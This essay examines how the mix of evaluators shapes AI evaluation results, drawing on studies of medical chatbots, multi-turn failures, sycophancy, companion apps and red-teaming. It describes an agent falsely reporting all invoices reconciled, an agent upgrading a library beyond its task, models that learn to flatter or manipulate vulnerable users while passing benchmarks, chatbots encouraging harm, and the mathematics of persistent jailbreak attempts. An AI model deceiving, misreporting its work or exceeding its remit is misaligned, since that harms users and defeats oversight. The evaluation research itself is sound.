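*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who run studies of how access to AI changes people's performance. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants and mostly recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations or social media. The experts also worried about participants' skill with AI, which varies between people and changes with use. Results from practised users who were easy to recruit may not hold for other people.

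### What the simulated patients missed

The simulated users in the trial had the same scenarios and chatbots as the real participants, but named a relevant condition far more often. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten conversations or in none, while real people given the same combination disagreed with one another.

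Simulated users' scores were inflated, and they also poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find hard. For the level of care, a ten-point difference between scenarios in simulated users' scores corresponded to a difference of only two to three points in real users' scores, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two.

Exam scores were just as misleading about how well users would do. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

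### Models that ask questions

If a model loses accuracy because users leave things out, asking them for the missing facts should help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who described their own symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, Google offered volunteers a chat in its Fitbit app and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to one of five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either standard medical-history questions or questions the model chose.

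A list counted as accurate if its first five entries included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% and those with freely chosen questions 72.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, these four versions were 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. That puts the user-led version at roughly 59% if the figure is a relative difference, or 47% if it is in percentage points.

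So people can often supply the missing facts when a model asks for them. Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not the user's decision, so the study doesn't address the other problem in the medical trial, where users received a correct suggestion and didn't use it. The accuracy figures are also based on the 1,228 participants, about 9%, who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed only 517 of these cases. Participants who reported a diagnosis resembled the rest in age, gender and type of illness, but people who see a doctor and then fill in a survey may describe their symptoms more carefully. In a separate sample of 1,509 people from a general survey panel, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit volunteers.

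A user can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots, which advise patients how urgently they need care, in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, an open medical model. They recognised emergencies such as vaginal bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the simulated user played the symptoms down, for instance by saying the bleeding had "basically stopped" or the trip to hospital might be wasted, the chatbots lowered the urgency and ended the conversation without further action.

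*SIM-UT* treats such remarks as adding no new clinical information. That is debatable for a remark that bleeding has stopped, but clearly right for one about a wasted trip. Worried people do talk this way, though we can't learn how often from simulations. A test that ended after the model's first reply would have counted all these conversations as successes.

### The same facts in different words

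A user's writing style can make a model's answer worse even when the message contains every necessary fact. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite test questions in the style of 1,200 invented people. They started with 100 short character descriptions and made 12 versions of each, adding one attribute at a time, such as "elderly", a native language or a level of education. They also used a language model to remove any rewrite that had lost information needed for the answer.

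The researchers then gave the rewritten questions to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The average gap between the best and worst quarters of personas was 20 on reading comprehension, 11 on common sense and 28 on data-science programming. Truong and colleagues call these percentage points, but they look more like relative differences. In their example, Qwen-3-32b's programming score starts at 0.18, so it couldn't fall by 28 points. It falls to 0.12, a drop of six points, or a third.

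Fourteen personas did poorly on all three question sets for at least six of the ten models. Nine of these personas had less than a high-school education, and four were elderly. The rewrites that led to low scores used simpler sentences and more words expressing uncertainty, while those that led to high scores sounded academic or technical. Testers who write like engineers would therefore get better answers even if they gave the model no extra facts.

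These rewrites are a language model's imitation of how an elderly person writes, not messages from real casual users, and Truong and colleagues warn against taking them as evidence of how any group really writes. The instructions also required correct grammar, so the study didn't measure how misspellings affect a model's replies. An evaluator could measure this by correcting only the spelling in copies of real messages and comparing the model's replies to both versions.

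### Details that arrive one at a time

Many people give instructions in pieces, starting with a rough request and adding requirements as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into parts. One of its arithmetic problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when he will be ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours, and it has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

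The researchers took about 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents, and split each into parts. GPT-4o-mini played the user and decided which part to reveal next. Fifteen models each attempted every version of every instruction ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions were split across several messages, and the average relative drop was 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to lower performance.

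Splitting an instruction across several turns reduced the models' consistency more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. Splitting the instruction lowered the 90th-percentile score by 16% on average, but more than doubled the gap between the two scores, to about 50 points. A tester who succeeds once in such a conversation therefore learns little about whether the next user will succeed.

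The models often guessed at the missing requirements, produced a full solution too early and then kept building on it. Careful users avoid this by stating every requirement at the start. Repeating all the earlier details in each new message recovered only 15% to 20% of the loss in the experiment.

Laban and colleagues don't claim that their simulated conversations represent real ones, and they think the true losses are probably larger, because real users wander off topic and may never supply all the facts. But the simulation may instead overstate the losses. The simulated user revealed at most one fact per message, which the researchers acknowledge is more extreme than most real conversations. A real person might also notice a wrong answer and object, while the simulated user only revealed the next fact. The scores for split instructions are generous, though, because a model could answer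 after every message and got credit if any answer was correct.

Newer models still have this weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on GPT-5 and later models and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulated users who changed their minds as well as adding details, and found relative drops of up to about 30% in tests that included GPT 5.1 and 5.5. Letting models look up information doesn't remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every search method tested gave worse answers when the question came in pieces, and the method that did best with complete questions declined the most.

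Long conversations aren't always worse, though. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building websites and found that GPT-4o did better over several messages than with a single long instruction, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse. FronTalk's simulated users gave detailed instructions at each step, so each message was a small, complete job, whereas the users in Laban's experiment withheld parts of a single job. This suggests that incomplete instructions hurt performance more than the number of messages does, which would explain why casual users get worse results than someone who plans a project in stages.

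Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, asked 26 American college students to use ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks and submit conversations they thought worth reflecting on, with a note on what they wanted and whether they got it. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with only one, but some of them were probably longer because a bad first answer made the student write again.

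### Failures that appear as a task goes on

Tool-oriented users usually give the model more material, such as a file, an error message or an example of the result they want. They are more likely to find failures that appear only after several steps, when the work is nearly finished or when somebody tries to use it.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models the same 542 programming tasks and added new requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation. Later turns rarely restored it. The losses were concentrated in requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs, both common in real projects.

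A test with only one follow-up request would make this problem look minor. If each of the seven later requests had a 7% chance of breaking something, about 40% of tasks would lose something by the end (1 − 0.93⁷ ≈ 0.40). With a 17% chance, about 73% would. The real risk varies with the request, but a developer who stops testing after the second turn could easily see a failure rate between 7% and 17% and consider it tolerable.

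*FronTalk* describes a similar problem with websites, where models often overwrote an earlier feature when the user asked for a new one. A user who looks only at the newest feature won't notice, but someone who has to publish the site will probably discover that an earlier feature, such as the contact form, has disappeared.

Coding agents can also run out of tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a program. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, several agents, including one that used GPT 5.1, reached their limit of 100 calls after the user's requirements changed. They might have finished with complete instructions from the start. These studies all used prepared tasks and scripted or simulated requests, so they show how models can fail in long projects but not how often working programmers run into these failures.

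Some failures don't show in the agent's final message. For example, an accountant asks an agent to match 300 invoices with payments. The agent matches 240, gets stuck, and reports that all the invoices are reconciled. Anyone who reads only the report will count this as a success. An evaluator has to open the spreadsheet and count the matches. This kind of check is easy for invoices but hard for a literature search, because nobody knows how many papers the agent should have found.

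An agent may also complete the task but make a change the user didn't want. For example, an agent asked to fix one failing test might fix it and then upgrade a shared library that another team depends on. To catch this, the evaluator needs a record of everything that changed and a clear statement, written before the agent starts, of what it is allowed to change. Without that statement, a reviewer who sees the upgrade may decide it was reasonable.

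### Work that passes tests but fails review

Automated tests check only what the people who wrote them thought of. A new function may pass all of them and still duplicate 200 lines from elsewhere in the program, or handle only the values the tests use. The program's maintainers would reject it because they will have to read and change that code for years.

An evaluator can use a random sample to estimate how often maintainers would reject changes that pass the tests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program and 600 pass. Maintainers review a random 100 of those 600 and would accept 60. The estimated share of usable changes is 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, give or take about 5 points, compared with 60% from the tests alone. Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so the evaluator should mix in some human-written changes, without saying which is which, and compare the acceptance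 rates.

Maintainers are well placed to judge such changes, but they shouldn't also write the requests, since they would mention requirements that a newcomer wouldn't think of. It is better to let a mix of users write the requests and have experts judge the results.

The way a user supervises an agent also affects what an evaluation finds. One user may approve every action, while another lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong. If either stops the agent from deleting a folder, the final result won't show that it tried. Approving each action isn't necessarily safer, because someone who has already approved forty requests may approve the next one without reading it.

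The evaluator has to keep the agent's full log, including refused actions and interruptions, to find these near-misses. Recording how much each tester lets the agent do without approval also helps. Novices recovered far fewer of their troubled coding sessions than experts did, so a pool of attentive programmers would make an agent look safer than it is for people who approve every action without checking it. Running some sessions with automatic approval, on a disposable copy of the files, would show what the agent does when nobody steps in.

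### Failures that nobody reports

A casual user omits facts about her situation because she doesn't know they matter, but the model can ask for them, as in the SymptomAI interviews. A tool-oriented user more often omits rules that seem obvious to her, such as keeping the old file names or not emailing the client. Few people would think to mention such a rule even if the model asked whether there was anything else.

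They also check different things. A casual user mostly checks whether the answer sounds sensible, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. One participant in the medical trial explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, including in accuracy and potential harm, but the lay people rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for the lay people to understand. The groups were very small, and the lay people were about 25 on average. Still, a developer that relied on such ratings could choose the model whose answers were easier to read and less accurate.

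A tool-oriented user can often check the result directly, by seeing whether the program runs or the totals agree. She will report a crash, but she is much less likely to report a feature that quietly stopped working three requests ago, because she would have to retest everything to notice. An accountant whose agent skipped 60 invoices may discover the mistake only at the end of the year and no longer connect it with the agent.

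Even users who notice a failure may give a good rating. The students in the study by Ojewale and colleagues rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, although 23.1% of their tasks failed. The researchers counted a failure only when a student's note or rating indicated one, so the 23.1% excludes wrong answers that students believed. The figure also isn't an estimate for all students, because participants chose which conversations to submit and were told to leave out private ones. They would seldom have thought it worth submitting a quick question whose answer they barely read.

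## What relational users reveal

A relational user may read a harmful reply in full and like it. For example, a man might spend his evenings talking to a chatbot about his divorce. Late one night, he writes that his wife has humiliated him and that he is about to send her a message saying so. The model replies that he has kept quiet long enough and deserves to be heard. He feels better, gives the reply a thumbs-up and sends the message.

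This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. A tester who asked for help with a difficult message to a former spouse would probably not see it. She hasn't spent two hours telling the model how angry she is, so it has no anger to match or plan to approve. The harm also comes the next morning, after the conversation ends, so neither the rating nor the transcript records it.

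### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI missed a failure of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

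OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways. It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experts inside the company talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

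None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh a few experts' unease against good results. It launched the model on the strength of those results, and later called that the wrong decision.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, so the model learned to produce replies like the ones people had approved of. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

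OpenAI thus relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to evaluate it. A model that has learned to win approval at the user's expense will do well in a test that measures approval, however many people take part. The A/B test had this weakness even though it was the most representative check that OpenAI ran.

Such a test can hide a harm by averaging away a drop in a small category, or by counting users' approval of harmful answers as success. Suppose personal advice makes up 2% of conversations, and a new model raises approval from 80% to 82% everywhere else but lowers it to 60% in personal advice. Overall approval still rises, to 81.6%, so the developer sees an improvement. Reporting personal advice as its own stratum would expose the drop. But if people like the harmful advice and approval there rises to 90%, separate reporting would give the model its highest score in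 the category where it performs worst.

OpenAI seems to have made both errors. It admits that personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year before. Giving this use more weight would help with the first error. The second calls for a different measure of success, such as having independent readers grade the replies against a written standard, or asking the user again a week later, when the man in the divorce might well rate the midnight reply differently. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

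OpenAI also promised an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models before release and comment on them. Users can describe worries in comments that they can't express with a thumbs-up. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot are almost by definition invested users, and they may not want to discuss something as personal as a divorce during a test. The other promises address the problem more directly. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

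### Models trained on users' approval

About five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation what training on approval can do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users talked to it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected ratings for the new version and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

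In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. At first, every user rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to do this within a few rounds, and its encouragement became more extreme as training went on.

The researchers then made the setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It told the two groups apart by a short background text, which portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The model still treated the groups differently when the text did not call anyone gullible.

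Standard tests missed this almost completely. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity and often found no change, even in models trained on users who all rewarded harm. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as it had before training. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

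A tester pool could easily miss it too. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random pool of 50 people has about a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Adding confident testers wouldn't help, because the model responds to signs of dependence that these testers don't show. They could ask the vulnerable users' questions word for word and still get good advice.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the background text, where the model could find it more easily than in most real chats. Commercial models also learn from many signals besides approval. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real people who reward harmful replies, which is plausible. OpenAI probably noticed the new GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because it affected so many people. It might have taken much longer if the model had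 been sycophantic to only one user in fifty.

### Warmth and sadness

Training a model to be friendlier can also make it less accurate, even when the training uses no ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

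The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four sets, by between 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above any of these averages.)

The researchers repeated the questions with a personal remark added. The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points. In one of the paper's examples, a sad user says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

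To check whether warmth caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point effect only to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

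The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A pool of engineers and red-teamers would therefore find little wrong with them. A tester who asks medical questions in a neutral tone would find part of the problem, and one who is sad, or convincingly pretends to be, would find more.

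Ibrahim and colleagues don't know how large the effect is in real products. It may be smaller, because developers of commercial chatbots may train for warmth more carefully and people may rarely combine a confession with a factual question. But it may be larger in companion products, because the models were trained on ordinary conversations and a company building a companion would probably use more intimate material. All five models date from 2024, so the gaps may be a different size in newer models.

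### Conversations that change a model's character

Long emotional conversations led to bad behavior in one of the first chatbots based on a large language model, a chat version of the search engine Bing that Microsoft opened to early users in February 2023. In long sessions it sometimes became hostile, and it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of fifteen or more questions could provoke such replies and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company then limited sessions to five turns.

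More recently, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured which conversations have this effect on three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. They averaged the activations for each character and for the model's normal replies. They then subtracted the average over all characters from the normal average to get a direction, v, which they call the Assistant Axis. For any later reply with activations h, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how close the model is to its usual character.

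Language models then played users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

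The drift depends on what the user says as well as on how long the conversation runs. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away. Long conversations probably matter because people disclose more as they go on, so a tester can't reproduce the effect by extending a coding session to fifteen turns.

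Practical questions can also return a model to its usual character. In one conversation, Qwen had been playing a criminal and gradually dropped the role after the user asked for ordinary explanations. Careful testers who interrupt an emotional conversation to ask for a source or a summary may therefore prevent the failure they are looking for.

Drift isn't harmful in itself, since a model can play a kind character as well as a cruel one. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between distance from the usual character and harmful replies, but they measured it by assigning the model roles and then asking harmful questions. The evidence for emotional conversations is a handful of cases. In one, a simulated user withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to be with the user forever and never ask them to change that. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish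 to leave the world behind.

The researchers replayed these conversations with a limit on the drift. Whenever the projection fell below a chosen value τ, they raised it to τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. With the limit in place, both models still offered support but encouraged the user to seek out other people. This result makes it more likely that the drift contributed to the bad replies. We can't infer from it how often real users would see such replies, because models played most of the users and none of the three models tested was among the most capable at the time.

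### Companion apps and general models in a crisis

Relational users also talk to products built for companionship, which may behave differently from general chatbots. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared Replika and three characters on Character.AI (a site where users create and share chatbot characters) with four general models, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, under the same conditions.

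A language model played six people at risk of suicide, from a teenager to an elderly widow. It played each person at two stages, ideation (suicidal thoughts but no specific plan) and planning (a method or time in mind). It held ten 20-turn conversations with each product for every person and stage, 960 in all. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for harmful behaviours, such as confirming a harmful belief, discouraging contact with other people or helping with the suicide plan. The table covers the five products for which the paper reports the average number of harmful behaviours at each stage.

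| Product | Harmful behaviours per conversation, ideation | Harmful behaviours per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 | 85.0% |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 16.7% |

The third Character.AI character, a bully, reached five or more in 86.7% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

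Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and the general models averaged 5.0. Grok raised the general models' average with 12.0, while the other three averaged about 2.7. Whether a company sells its product as a companion is therefore an imperfect guide to how the product responds to someone in a crisis.

The stage of the crisis also mattered. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better when the user had a plan, perhaps because explicit statements are easier to recognise, while Grok and the companion apps in the table did worse. An evaluator would therefore overrate GPT-5.5 by testing only explicit plans, or Replika by testing only vague thoughts.

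Liao and colleagues judged that Grok had recognised the user's risk in 85% of its conversations, yet it showed five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5% of them. Companion apps often listened without judging, but they provided crisis referrals far less often than the general models (5.4% compared with 82.9%). A distressed user could easily find such a conversation comforting and rate it highly.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not the labels that GPT-5.4 gave to the conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may be biased. The judge may also be more sensitive to the explicit language of the planning stage. Three characters can't represent the tens of millions on Character.AI, especially as the researchers picked the bully for its hostility.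 The differences between the best and worst products are probably too large for these problems to explain, but the findings apply only to people in a suicidal crisis, who account for a small part of relational use.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how small that part is. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

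The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they could change significantly as its methods and users changed. If the shares have stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other two groups.

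Rare conditions are hard to count, as OpenAI points out with a comparison to medical screening. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, which gives an estimate of 0.235% instead of 0.15%. If it wrongly flags 0.2%, the estimate rises to about 0.33%, more than double the true rate.

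These are shares of users, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails those users. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies in real conversations by about 65% for suicide and self-harm and 80% for emotional reliance, but did not publish the rates themselves. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%.

OpenAI did publish scores on tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. On emotional reliance, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the remaining 3% is not a failure rate for ordinary use either. The standard is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

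In the same announcement, OpenAI went further than it had promised after the GPT-4o update, saying it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

### Harmless and helpful conversations

Most people who confide in a chatbot probably come to no harm, and many probably benefit, so the evidence above can give a distorted picture of how often relational use goes wrong. Suppose that 31% of weekly users seek personal support at least occasionally, as in the British survey, and that they include all of the 0.15% who show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. Those signs would then appear in about 0.5% of support-seeking users that week (0.15 / 31). The two percentages come from different populations, but even a large error would leave most support-seeking users without such signs.

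Conversations from a companion app suggest the same, though less clearly. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected 43,851 snippets of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit between 2021 and 2026. Three language models screened them for eight kinds of unsafe content, including manipulation, verbal aggression and self-harm. At least two of the three models flagged 8,666 snippets, or about 20%.

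That 20% is not a failure rate for Replika, because users chose what to share, as they did with the Reddit posts behind the therapy ranking. Models used as judges also tended to flag harmless conversations. The categories included sexual content, which many adult users want from a companion and which made up about 48% of the 2,123 snippets the researchers later labelled in detail. The 20% could also be too low, because the judges had trouble recognising manipulation. The labelled snippets averaged only seven messages, too few to show someone gradually giving up their friends.

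The evidence on benefits is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which companions reduced loneliness, but also a survey in which the effect on well-being depended on the user. A model can help users on average and still seriously harm a minority, as in the simulation where 98% of users got good advice.

An evaluator therefore needs both groups and should report their results separately. A random sample of 1,000 support-seeking users would include only about five with signs of heightened attachment, far too few to measure how a model treats them, and recruiting more raises practical and ethical difficulties. But a test made up entirely of people in crisis would favour a model that treats every sad message as an emergency. Only ordinary relational users would reveal that failure, for example when the model gives a suicide hotline number to someone who says she misses her dead dog.

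## What adversarial users reveal

Adversarial users seek out harmful replies, whereas relational users who get one usually weren't looking for it. An adversarial user can also try again after a refusal. If a model refuses her request for instructions for making a poison 999 times and answers it once, its failure rate is only 0.1%, but she has the instructions. Evaluators therefore need to know how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed at least once, which depends on how many times she tries.

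### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
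|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a developer makes its model ten times harder to break, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That stops someone who gives up after an evening, but not someone with months to spend. Testers can also make too few attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a red team that makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding nothing, and the developer could then truthfully report that every attack failed.

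Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers adapt. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If she learns something in the first 100 that raises her chance to 0.5% for each of the other 900, her overall chance is 99%. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports such learning among 20 South Koreans who tried to make language models produce stereotypes. Participants succeeded more often after their first success, and they wanted to see examples that had worked for others.

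Attackers also share what works. If 1,000 people try once each, with a 0.1% chance of success, about one of them will succeed. If that person publishes a method that works half the time, about 500 of the next 1,000 people who try it will succeed.

The formula can also overestimate the danger. Suppose half of the attackers want something the model can't produce, while the rest have a 0.2% chance per attempt. The average chance is still 0.1%, but only 43% of attackers will succeed within 1,000 attempts. The formula also leaves out intervention by developers. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. The 63% therefore illustrates the effect of persistence, and a real estimate would need data on how attackers learn and when developers stop them.

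Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of a model attacked by users working together. Microsoft had tested Tay in user studies with varied groups of people before opening it to the public on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, a coordinated group of users got it to post offensive messages. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company apologised two days after the launch. More participants of the same kind would probably not have revealed the weakness, since people in a user study have little reason to organise an attack.

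### Who the red-teamers are

Developers recruit people to attack their models because ordinary testers rarely do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The workers also differed widely in skill.

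With such a lopsided pool, the success rate depends on whether one counts attacks or attackers. Suppose the 50 busiest people succeed in 40% of their attempts and the other 274 in 10%. The success rate is then 34% per attack, but the average attacker's rate is only about 15%. (These two rates are invented.)

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the busiest and most skilled workers had distorted their comparison of models, and found that the main results held. The limited range of attacks was a bigger problem. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some submitted many near-copies of one attack. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

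More recent studies suggest that many red-teamers have a technical background. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Twenty treated the work as searching for prompts that succeed, and the other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Only three worked on multi-turn conversations, so most of these collections would miss failures that develop gradually.

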